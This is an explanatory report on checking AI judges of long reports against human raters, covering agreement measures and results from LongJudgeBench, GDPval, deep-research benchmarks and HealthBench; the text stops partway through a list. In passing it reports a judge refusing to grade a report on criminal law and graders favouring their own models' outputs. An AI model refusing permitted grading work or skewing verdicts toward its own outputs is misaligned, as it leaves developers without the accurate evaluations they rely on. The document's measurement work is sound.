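# Checking AI judges of long-form output against human raters

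## What it means to validate an automated judge of long texts

Language models now write research reports, literature surveys, clinical answers and business documents that run to thousands of words. Experts take a long time to read these texts carefully, so developers often use a second language model to evaluate them. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). A judge here is a language model or trained grader that scores, compares or checks another model's output. A long-form output is a text or other deliverable of roughly a thousand words or more, whose quality depends on the whole as well as on its individual statements.

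Validating a judge means comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same outputs. The person's verdict, or human label, serves as the reference, but people often disagree about long texts, which makes the reference uncertain. The result is usually a single number, such as 90% agreement. How informative that number is depends on how many of the outputs were bad and on whether people will rely on single verdicts or only on averages.

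### What a judge receives and returns

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a judge's input as an instruction and one or more texts to judge. The instruction contains the original request, the kind of verdict wanted and any further guidance. The judge returns a verdict in a fixed format, often with a written explanation.

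A pointwise judge reads one output and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10, or a label, such as pass or fail. A pairwise judge reads two outputs for the same request and names the better one; this verdict is a pairwise preference. A listwise judge ranks several outputs at once. Two scores can be converted into a preference, and a ranking of three reports into three preferences, but a preference doesn't show whether either report is good. Ties complicate the conversion. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, let their human raters declare ties, so they had to choose how close two numerical judge scores had to be to count as equal.

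Pairwise judges also have position bias, meaning they tend to prefer whichever text comes first (or second). The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the two runs pick different texts, as Han and Kim (2026) did in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. This takes a lot of computation with long outputs, since two reports of 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) add 20,000 tokens of input to every run. Chen and colleagues also found that some judges ran out of input space when given long texts along with further guidance.

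That guidance is usually a rubric or a reference answer. A rubric is a list of criteria, each of which an output either meets or does not meet. A reference answer, such as an expert's own report on the question, gives the judge something to compare the output against. Without either, the judge relies on whatever notion of quality it acquired in training. A rubric makes a verdict easier to check because a person can look at one criterion at a time, but whoever writes the rubric makes part of the judgement by choosing the criteria. In ScholarQA-CS2, the test of scientific research reports that Hwang and colleagues examined, language models also write the rubrics.

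### What length adds to the task

A long report can fail in ways that a paragraph cannot. It may leave out a subtopic the request called for, which a reader will notice only if they know what should be there. It may give one figure in the summary and a different one in the fourth section. It may cite forty sources, some of which do not support the sentences that cite them, and a reader can find this out only by opening the sources.

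ScholarQA-CS2 measures some of this with four metrics. Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report contains. Answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question. Citation precision is the share of citations that fully or partly support the claims they accompany, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. None of these metrics covers consistency between sections. Human labels on long texts are also limited, because they often rest on a sample of the text. When experts rated citations for Hwang and colleagues, for example, they picked five to eight central claims per report.

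Fluent writing hides these faults. Chen and colleagues describe a well-organised answer of about 12,000 tokens that spent only a few sentences on what the user had asked. The judge scored it 9.26 and the human scored it 5.87. Most published tests of judges don't include such cases because their texts are short. Chen and colleagues measured seven established test sets and found mean output lengths of 94 to 446 tokens, compared with about 9,250 in LongJudgeBench, their own long-form collection.

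### The price of a human label

The experts in the ScholarQA-CS2 study took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, or 90 minutes if they also rated each measure, and earned an average of $31 an hour. Professionals grading work products for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) took over an hour on average for a single comparison. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. Expert annotation of 640 reports for LongJudgeBench, however, cost only about $2,260, or $3.50 a report.

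Ten systems that each answer 100 questions produce 1,000 reports. If a rater needs 45 to 50 minutes to read three reports, reading all of them once takes around 260 hours. A developer who changes a system every week cannot repeat that each time, even if raters' pay is moderate, so human checks nearly always cover a small part of what the judge has graded.

### Measures of agreement

To illustrate how the common measures behave, suppose experts pass 90 of 100 reports and an automated judge passes 94 of the same 100.

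| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 87 | 7 | 94 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Here it is 87 plus 3 out of 100, or 90%. When both raters are human, this rate is called inter-rater agreement, and it provides a baseline for the judge's rate. A rate of 70% for the judge is poor if two experts agree on 95% of reports, but respectable if they agree on 71%.

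Ninety per cent sounds like a good judge. But the experts rejected ten reports, and the judge caught three of them.

Cohen's kappa exposes part of the problem by correcting for chance. Two raters who pass nearly everything will agree often even if they hand out their verdicts blindly. Let *p_o* be the observed agreement, and *p_e* the agreement to expect from two raters who keep their own pass rates but assign their verdicts at random. Then

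κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*)

In the example, random verdicts would both be passes in 0.90 × 0.94 = 84.6% of cases and both be fails in 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.6%, so *p_e* is 85.2%. Kappa is 0.048 / 0.148, or about 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The F1 score is calculated separately for each label. It is twice the number of cases where the judge and the human both chose that label, divided by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. For "pass" this gives 174/184, or 0.95, and for "fail" 6/16, or 0.38. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.66, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Reporting only the F1 of the common label would hide the judge's weakness on the rarer one. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) warns of the same effect on rating scales, where F1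 also depends on where researchers split the scale into two classes. In one comparison of an expert with crowd workers, F1 ranged from 45 to 95 (out of 100) depending on the split.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of good reports that the judge passes (87 of 90) and the share of bad reports that it fails (3 of 10), which comes to 0.63. All these values are easier to interpret when compared with those of a judge that passes every report unread.

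| Measure | Example judge | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0 |
| F1 for "pass" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Bad reports caught | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Kappa changes with the share of bad reports even if the judge stays the same. If the judge keeps its error rates but only two reports in 100 are bad, agreement rises to 95% and kappa drops to about 0.18. With 50 bad reports in 100, agreement is 63% and kappa is about 0.27. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its deliberately lopsided validation sets, one of which shows agreement on 49 of 50 items. It instead reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. These measures do not drop sharply when labels are skewed, but they can make a bad judge look good.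 On the 100 reports, PABAK is 0.80 for both the example judge and the useless judge that passes everything, and AC1 is slightly higher for the useless judge, at 0.89 against 0.88.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that researchers should choose judges by balanced accuracy, because it does not shift with the share of bad items. In one of their cases, with 83 violations among 1,000 items, judge A caught 76% of the violations and judge B 57%. B scored higher on plain accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), while A scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A is not better for every user, though, because it raised 133 false alarms to B's 69, and someone may have to read them all. Collot and colleagues also reject kappa, partly because it measures consistency between two raters, whereas a judge should be accurate against the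 truth. That argument is strong for rule violations, which are matters of fact, but weaker for research reports, where the "truth" is the opinion of one or two experts and others might have decided differently.

When verdicts are scores rather than labels, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's *r* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ compare only their order. None of the three detects a constant difference, so a judge that gives every report two points more than the experts do still correlates perfectly with them. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of 0.80 or more with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a test that compared their kappa with the kappa between humans. The intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's α, which Unell and colleagues list beside the rank correlations,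 can also account for one rater scoring consistently higher than another.

### Raw agreement and kappa on real data

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of agreement rates with kappa. It ran 21 judges from nine providers, including models released up to March 2026, on three public test sets and collected about 541,000 verdicts. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items with an objectively correct answer, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. The texts in all three are short. Chen and colleagues measured average output lengths of 194, 446 and 195 tokens, respectively, so the results don't directly show how well the judges evaluate reports.

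| Test set | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa | Mean gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.38–0.51 | 39 |
| JudgeBench | 0.65–0.96 | 0.27–0.88 | 24 |
| RewardBench | 0.83–0.96 | 0.62–0.90 | 10 |

Every judge's kappa was lower than its agreement rate on every set. Norman and colleagues call this difference "kappa deflation" and conclude that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

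More than half of the MT-Bench gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 seems to come from ties, however, and not from the correction for chance. The agreement rate leaves out the items that humans called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement near one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement. If kappa covered only the items behind the 85%, where chance agreement is about one half, it would be near 0.70. Under Cohen's formula, balanced labels make chance agreement as low as it can be, although Norman and colleagues say that the balanced labels of MT-Bench raise it and explain the gap that way. RewardBench is a cleaner case because it has two options in random order, and its gap is close to what the correction for chance alone would produce.

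Norman and colleagues found that the choice of test set changed which judge looked best. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Repeating a judge's run was also a poor substitute for checking it against people. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict (a test–retest reliability of 0.992), yet the rate at which it preferred the text in one position differed from 50% by 19 percentage points. The researchers recommend that anyone validating a judge report kappa alongside raw agreement, swap the order of the texts, repeat the runs, and use at least two test sets of different kinds.

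### Single outputs and whole systems

All the measures so far work at the instance level, comparing each judge verdict with the human label for the same output. At the system level, researchers average the verdicts over many outputs of each system, then check whether the judge and humans rank the systems in the same order. Agreement is usually higher at the system level because averaging removes random errors. On full research reports, Hwang and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.25 at the instance level and 0.40 at the system level. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and judge ratings of single samples correlated at 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, and agreement rose substantially when the ratings were averaged per model.

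The invented judge shows why a ranking can survive many wrong verdicts. It passes 96.7% of good reports and 70% of bad ones. If *x* is a system's true pass rate, Collot and colleagues show that the rate the judge measures is

*y* = 0.967*x* + 0.70(1 − *x*)

A system with a true pass rate of 90% gets 94%, and one with a true rate of 70% gets about 89%. The ranking is correct, but the 20-point difference shrinks to about 5 points, which takes many more reports to distinguish from noise. The shrinkage factor, 0.967 − 0.70 = 0.267, is Youden's *J*, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

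Averaging many verdicts gives a reliable ranking only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on every system. If it gives higher scores to the style of one developer's model, more verdicts will only make the wrong ranking more certain. *FindLink* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.958 between judge and human averages over 12 systems, yet the human reviewers gave one of those systems 3.48 out of 5 and the judge gave it 2.25.

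Han and Kim ran a preregistered test of whether AI judges produce stable rankings. Five current judges compared answers from nine systems on 4,000 items from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. The request and both answers together totaled at most 6,000 tokens, so most of the answers were much shorter than a long report. The median kappa for single verdicts was 0.22. Kendall's τ with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67; Han and Kim had predicted more than 0.8. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, the best judges reversed the human order of two, and the worst reversed fifteen.

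Kappa is low partly because each item carried only one user's vote, and users vote erratically. But the judges were all compared against the same votes, so this cannot explain why some ranked the systems well and others badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the human preference on 22 of 23 clearly separated pairs of systems. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, failed to reproduce it on eight of the 23 at any sample size tested. Evidently, neither a judge's size or general ability nor a large number of verdicts predicts how well it matches human preferences here.

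### Two purposes of a human check

People check a judge for two reasons. A developer who wants to know whether the new version of a system beats the old one needs an accurate average score and can tolerate mistakes on individual reports. A hospital or law firm that plans to use the reports needs each verdict to be right.

The accuracy of a judge's average score depends only on its net error. The judge in the example wrongly passed seven reports and wrongly failed three, so it overstates the pass rate by four percentage points. A judge with ten wrong passes and ten wrong fails would agree with the experts on only 80% of the reports but still get the average right. Evaluators can correct an average by having humans label a random sample, measuring the judge's average error on that sample, and subtracting it from the judge's overall score. Prediction-powered inference is a family of methods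 that make this correction and estimate the uncertainty in the corrected score.

When individual verdicts matter, all ten errors count, and the average error does not show which reports are affected. Escalation helps by keeping the judge's verdict where there is reason to trust it and sending the remaining items to a human. The share of items that need no human is called the rule's coverage. Escalation needs some signal of which verdicts are doubtful, because random checks find errors slowly. A person who reads 20 of the 94 passed reports will find, on average, one or two of the seven bad ones.

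Correcting individual verdicts can make the estimated pass rate less accurate. If an expert rereads the six reports that the judge failed and passes the three good ones, agreement rises from 90% to 93%, at 94% coverage. But the pass rate also rises, from 94% to 97%, which is further from the true rate of 90%. Treating the six reports as a random sample would also overstate the judge's error rate, which is 50% among them but only 10% across all reports.

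## Comparisons of judge and expert verdicts on whole outputs

AI judges and experts usually agree between 50% and 75% of the time on whole research answers and professional documents. The variation comes partly from the judges themselves and partly from how researchers count ties, which systems they compare, and how carefully their raters read.

### LongJudgeBench

Chen and colleagues published the broadest of these comparisons, LongJudgeBench, in June 2026. It has 1,944 items from six datasets, and the outputs average about 9,250 tokens. Five datasets came with human verdicts from earlier projects. One is *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), for which Du, Xu and colleagues had experts score reports by commercial research agents, which search the web and write up what they find. Chen and colleagues made the sixth, RealDeepResearch.

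| Dataset | What people judged | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 200 Chinese research reports; three experts scored each | 18,013 |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 Chinese and English research reports; two annotators scored each | 10,131 |
| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer science topics; two experts ranked them in groups of four | 28,758 |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 263 pairs of creative texts; professional evaluators scored both | 3,509 |
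| VerifyBench | 316 chains of reasoning; annotators marked the final answer right or wrong | 3,053 |
| MA | 90 pairs of medical reviews; eight annotators compared each pair | 4,764 |

Only the research reports, surveys and medical reviews are clearly long documents. Half of the VerifyBench outputs have fewer than 1,700 tokens, and the verdict there depends on one final answer.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges. They ran Qwen3-32B both with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before the verdict), for a total of eight judges. Each judge worked with no guidance, with a rubric, with a reference answer, and with both a rubric and a reference answer. To score these 32 combinations, they turned all scores and rankings into preferences between pairs of outputs and counted how many matched the human preference. On VerifyBench, they counted matching right-or-wrong labels instead.

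Mean accuracy over the 32 combinations was 0.564. Twelve combinations exceeded 0.60, and the best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 0.674. Averaged over the eight judges, the published results show that guidance helped unevenly.

| Dataset | No guidance | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| RealDeepResearch | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| SurGE, structure | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
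| SurGE, content | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 0.58 | 0.58 | – |
| VerifyBench | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| MA | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

About three quarters of the average gain from references, which look like the most useful form of guidance, comes from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct answer. A judge that has it can compare two answers instead of solving the problem. On the other datasets with references, the gain averages about two points. Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where the experts had scored the reports on set dimensions, but lowered accuracy on the content of surveys and on medical reviews. Giving judges both a rubric and a reference produced a slightly lower average than the reference alone (0.579 against 0.587).

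A stronger general model was not reliably a better judge. GPT-5.2 scored below the much smaller Qwen3-32B on average, and enabling thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's average from 0.576 to 0.525, although it helped on RealDeepResearch. With a rubric, GPT-5.2 matched only 20% of the experts' preferences about survey content, and its rankings correlated negatively with theirs (Spearman's ρ of −0.34). For each of these verdicts, it had to rank four surveys totaling about 115,000 tokens.

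### What counted as an error

Chen and colleagues describe 0.564 as only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from choosing between two outputs at random. That baseline is too high for much of the benchmark, because they counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human verdict exactly. If the annotators put one report slightly ahead and the judge gave both reports an 8, the judge was marked wrong. It was also marked wrong if it gave no verdict because the prompt exceeded its input limit or because it refused to grade a report on criminal law.

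Counting ties as errors can lower a judge's accuracy substantially. On RealDeepResearch, GPT-4o-mini without guidance had an accuracy of 0.354, apparently much worse than chance, but its Kendall's τ with the annotators was 0.29. If neither the judge nor the annotators had tied any reports, that τ would correspond to an accuracy of about 0.65. The two figures are consistent if the judge tied roughly half the pairs and agreed with the annotators on about 70% of the others, though refusals may account for some of the gap. Half credit for those ties would raise its accuracy to about 0.60. A tie is of little use for choosing between two reports, but it does less damage than confidently picking the worse one, and this accuracy measure counts both as errors.

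The choice of items also affects the average. The VerifyBench items come from a subset built from cases on which strong models disagreed, so low scores there are partly by design. WritingPreferenceBench, by contrast, selected pairs in which people saw a clear difference. It trained eleven professional evaluators for eight hours, kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3, and removed texts with factual or grammatical errors. The two texts in each pair also have similar lengths. The judges still matched the human preferences only 58% of the time, and tied or careless human labels are unlikely to explain that result.

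### What $2,260 of annotation bought

RealDeepResearch produced the lowest average accuracy of the six datasets, 0.446, and its human labels were cheap. Two annotators read each of the 640 reports for a total of about $2,260, or $1.77 for each of the 1,280 readings. Annotators of the medical reviews in MA earned about 100 yuan an hour. At that rate, and at about seven yuan to the dollar, $1.77 pays for seven or eight minutes with a report whose median length is 9,610 tokens. The MA project spent about 58,000 yuan on its annotations. Divided among 720 individual comparisons, that pays for up to 48 minutes each, or less if the money also covered other ratings. Each comparison covered two reviews that together are about as long as one RealDeepResearch report.

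Seven or eight minutes is enough to form an impression of a report's organisation and layout, but it gives a reader little chance of finding hidden logical flaws. The annotators scored logical structure, presentation and bias, and Chen and colleagues say they did not ask them for exhaustive fact-checking. But the bias score was supposed to cover logical fallacies and misleading statements, and the researchers had used prompts designed to introduce hidden logical flaws into a quarter of the reports.

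The annotators agreed fairly well. Chen and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.76 for the average of the two raters, which the standard formula converts to a reliability of 0.76 / (2 − 0.76), or about 0.61, for a single rater. But raters can agree on a first impression, so this does not show that either of them read closely. The low accuracy on this dataset is best interpreted as disagreement about structure and presentation, made worse by the strict treatment of ties. It is weak evidence about whether the judges can assess a report's research.

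The problem remains even with careful labels. On MA, where eight annotators labeled each comparison, the judges averaged 0.50. MA has only 90 pairs, so each judge's score has a standard error of about five points, but none of the 32 combinations scored above 0.60.

### Two reports that looked better than they were

Chen and colleagues examined two of Qwen3-Max's errors in detail. One is the 12,000-token answer mentioned earlier, which the judge scored far higher than people did. The user wanted to simulate an external electric field acting on a single-atom catalyst in Gaussian, a chemistry program, but didn't know how the molecule was oriented, so the difficulty was choosing the field's direction. The answer instead explained the program's syntax at length and discussed a second program.

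In the other case, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a method of sending data that the user attributed to the AI company Anthropic. The report, about 14,000 tokens long, mainly described a different streaming feature in Anthropic's programming interface. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

Both errors are plausible consequences of length. A long report on a neighbouring topic contains most of the right vocabulary and many correct statements, and a judge without expert knowledge may not notice that they answer another question. The content of the reports makes these cases convincing, more than the scores do. The judge's score was 3.4 points above the human score in one case and 3.5 in the other, but a generous judge would produce such gaps on good reports too.

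### The effects of length and order

To test whether length itself confuses judges, Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four equal groups by length and ran four of the stronger judges without guidance. Accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench, but peaked in the second-shortest group on DeepResearch Bench. Some judges were more accurate on longer creative writing, and medical reviews showed no consistent pattern.

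These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of length. Harder problems tend to need longer chains of reasoning, so the decline on VerifyBench may come from difficulty. For pairs, the researchers used the average length of the two outputs, which hides the difference between them. In SurGE, for example, one system's surveys average 2,156 tokens and another's average 47,028. The groups are also small, with about 22 pairs each for the medical reviews and 75 for *DeepResearch Bench*.

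Length can also affect a judge's score. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, used GPT-4o to grade 100 reports from each of four research agents. Gemini's reports were the longest, averaging about 9,200 tokens, and scored lowest for overall quality (2.93 out of 4). Yet they averaged 3.38 across the four specific aspects of quality, compared with 3.30 for Perplexity's reports, which were about 1,200 tokens long and scored 3.07 overall. Fan and colleagues suspect that the judge penalised long reports, but they had no human scores for these 400 reports, and human raters might have marked the long ones down too. The suspected bias is the opposite of the one in Chen and colleagues' two examples, where long, thorough-looking reports scored too high.

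The order in which a judge sees two texts has a clearer effect. Chen and colleagues showed the judge each pair of creative texts and medical reviews in both orders and counted how often it picked the same position both times, thereby reversing its preference. A judge that chose at random would do this half the time.

| Judge, without guidance | Reversals, creative writing | Reversals, medical reviews |
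|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B without thinking | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

A judge that rarely reverses its verdict when the order of the outputs is swapped can still be wrong. When a judge does reverse itself, exactly one of its two verdicts matches the human preference, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%. Excluding them gives its accuracy on the verdicts that survived the swap, assuming it declared no ties. On creative writing, this is only about 57% for Kimi-K2.6 and about 72% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although barely more than a third of DeepSeek's verdicts survived. Swapping the order therefore identified DeepSeek's better verdicts but was nearly useless for Kimi, whose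 preferences were stable but often differed from those of the human evaluators.

### GDPval's automated grader

GDPval tests judges on professional work, including spreadsheets, slide decks, technical drawings and videos as well as text. Patwardhan and colleagues gave AI models tasks that take a professional about seven hours on average, and experts judged the results against a human professional's work in blind comparisons. An expert's first assessment of a deliverable took 109 minutes on average, which costs about $86 at median wages. As a cheaper option, the researchers trained an experimental grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

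Both figures give partial credit for ties. Each verdict has a value of 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between an expert's verdict *H* and the grader's verdict *A* is

1 − |*H* − *A*|

Identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a preference as 0.5. This is more lenient than LongJudgeBench's rule, which scores the last case as 0.

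Neither agreement figure corrects for chance, and chance agreement could be high because experts usually preferred the human's work. Patwardhan and colleagues list how often the experts preferred the deliverables of four OpenAI models: 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. A grader that always picked the human's work without opening any files would agree with the experts on 71% of these comparisons, minus half the share of ties. That may be as good as the real grader. The comparison is rough because the real grader's 65.7% also covers models from other companies, and at least one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, did better, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. Still, 66% agreement between grader and expert, against 71% between experts, is weak evidence that the grader can nearly replace an expert. The researchers considered Cohen's kappa and similar measures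 less suitable because the verdicts form an ordered scale, but weighted versions of kappa exist for such scales and would have helped here.

The same imbalance explains part of the variation in agreement between models. Agreement was highest on the work of weak models, which both the experts and the grader could easily tell from a professional's. It was lower on the work of capable OpenAI models, where the grader also fell further behind the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that language models favour their own outputs. This weakness is a problem because developers most need a grader for their newest and strongest models.

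The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks. It had no internet access, so it could not check tasks that involved finding music online. It could run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks. It displayed some documents in the wrong fonts and had trouble with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues left these 12 tasks out of the agreement figure, along with any case in which the grader crashed or returned no valid score. Chen and colleagues counted such failures as errors, so the GDPval figure is more favourable on this point too.

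In a follow-up study, Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's and asked other experts how bad they were. The most common answer was "acceptable but subpar". In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. Experts judged the work bad or catastrophic in around 29% of ratings, including about 3% where they judged it catastrophic. The agreement rate gives every comparison equal weight, so a grader that missed all the catastrophic failures could score the same as one that erred only on close calls.

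### Deep-research benchmarks

Several groups that test research agents have measured how often their experts agree with each other, as well as with the AI judge. *DeepResearch Bench* has the most detailed comparison of judging methods. Three experts scored each of four agents' reports on 50 Chinese tasks, and Du and colleagues checked how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge, preferred the same report in each pair as the experts did. It agreed with them 58.9% of the time when simply asked for a score, and 71.3% of the time when given weighted criteria for the task and a reference report for comparison. Agreement was 66.6% without the reference report and 68.3% with one fixed set of criteria for all tasks. Swapping the positions of the reference and the report under review lowered agreement by 1.8 points.

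The experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time, so the judge matched them slightly better than they matched one another. The published percentages are consistent with 900 verdicts (300 pairs of reports, three experts), which would make the judge's lead 26 verdicts. The agents' average scores hardly distinguished a good judging method from a poor one. Their correlation with the experts' averages was 0.995 for the full method and 0.989 for the plain request. Both were high because, with only four agents of differing quality, almost any method ranks them correctly.

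Newer judges have not clearly improved on this result. Chen and colleagues tested eight judges on the same 200 reports, including the small GPT-4o-mini and much more recent models. With a rubric, all eight scored between 0.69 and 0.72. These scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier 71.3%, because they measure agreement with the average of the three experts. Still, such similar scores from judges of very different ability suggest that agreement is limited partly by the labels, on which the experts themselves often disagreed.

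Li, Chang and colleagues obtained higher agreement in *ResearchQA* (2025), a collection of scholarly questions drawn from published survey articles. Their experts, nearly all doctoral students, compared answers from two systems that searched for papers before writing. The benchmark asks for answers of about 250 words, so its results are weak evidence about long reports. The experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. The best judge, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with the experts about 71% of the time when the researchers asked it directly which answer was better, and about 74% when they added points for each rubric item an answer covered.

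The table below shows these results beside those of three other projects. The first row comes from Hwang and colleagues' study of ScholarQA-CS2. That study also lists the figures for OpenScholar, a 2024 project by Asai and colleagues on answering scientific questions, and for DeepResearchGym, a 2025 test environment by Coelho and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Systems compared | Agreement between humans | Agreement of judge and humans |
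|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| *ResearchQA* | 2 | 84% | 74% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | κ = 0.87 | κ = 0.72 |

DeepResearchGym's figures are kappas, which cannot be placed on the same scale as percentages, and even the percentages measure different things. The figures therefore don't show that ResearchQA has the best judge or OpenScholar the worst.

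### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The way a study scores ties can change the measured agreement by many points. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of reports and call 20 of them ties. The judge never declares a tie, and it picks the experts' favourite in 60 of the other 80 pairs. If verdicts must match exactly, as in LongJudgeBench, its agreement is 60%. If ties earn half credit, as in GDPval, it is 70%. If researchers leave out the pairs that experts tied, it is 75%. *ResearchQA* comes closest to the last method. Li and colleagues tested the judge only against votes that favoured one answer, and gave it partial credit when it could not decide.

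Hwang and colleagues counted a tie as agreement only when both raters chose it, which is one reason their percentages are so low. They write that giving half credit when only one of two experts called a tie would raise agreement between experts from 55.0% to 82.9%. That figure cannot be right, because the experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, so half credit could add at most 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. Counting such pairs as full agreement, or leaving them out, could produce 82.9%. The rule for ties clearly has a large effect in their data, but its exact size is uncertain.

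Some agreement figures count different things. Fan and colleagues had experts rank three reports for each of 120 queries and report that 61.11% of the judge's rankings matched exactly. Other researchers have listed this figure beside pairwise agreement rates, but it is unclear what it counts. It can't be a share of 120 rankings, since 73 matches would be 60.8% and 74 would be 61.7%. It does equal 220 out of 360, which could count three experts' rankings for each query, the positions of single reports, or pairs of reports. Chance agreement would be one in six for rankings, one in three for positions and one in two for pairs, so 61% would be a good result if it counts rankings but a poor one if it counts pairs.

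Fan and colleagues' other measure of agreement is also optimistic, because they calculated it on the same 120 reports they had used to tune the judge. They adjusted its instructions by hand until its scores on those reports came close to the experts' averages. The remaining difference for quality was 0.72 points on a five-step scale from 0 to 4, larger than the 0.61-point gap in overall quality between the best and worst of the four agents they later compared. Averaging over 100 reports per agent reduces random error, but a single score is weak evidence of which agent wrote the better report.

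The choice of systems affects agreement at least as much as the way agreement is counted. Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for subsets of their six systems, keeping the same experts, judge and rule for ties.

| Systems included | Agreement between experts | Agreement of judge and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Two of very different quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Three of different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
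| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |

The rate at which the judge's verdict on a pair of reports matches the expert's nearly halves between the top row and the bottom one, from over 80% to less than 50%. The same judge can therefore appear much more reliable when a group tests it on one excellent and one poor system than on two good ones. The bottom row is closest to what developers usually need, which is to choose between versions of one product, because it compares a research agent with a variant built on a smaller, specially trained model.

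## Checks of single criteria and claims

Researchers can split the judging of a long output into many small decisions instead of asking the judge for one verdict. They write a rubric or extract the output's factual claims, and the judge decides each criterion or claim separately. People then check a sample of these decisions. Checking whether a report gives the right operating margin for 2025 takes far less time than deciding whether the whole report is good.

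A formula turns the decisions back into a score. If criterion *j* has weight *w_j*, and *s_j* is 1 when the judge thinks the output meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual score is

score = Σ *w_j s_j* / Σ *w_j*

AI judges agree with human raters more often on single criteria than on whole outputs, and in one case they agreed on more than 95% of the criteria. The overall score can still be wrong, because it also depends on the choice of criteria, their weights and the direction of the judge's errors.

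### HealthBench's test of its grader

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to clinical answers. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. The answers are chat replies, usually much shorter than a report.

The researchers tested the grader in four steps:

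1. They defined 34 general criteria, such as sending a user with an emergency to urgent care, and attached one to a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it applied.
2. Physicians read answers from various models and marked each attached criterion as met or not met, which produced 60,896 labels.
3. GPT-4.1 made the same decisions without seeing the physicians' labels.
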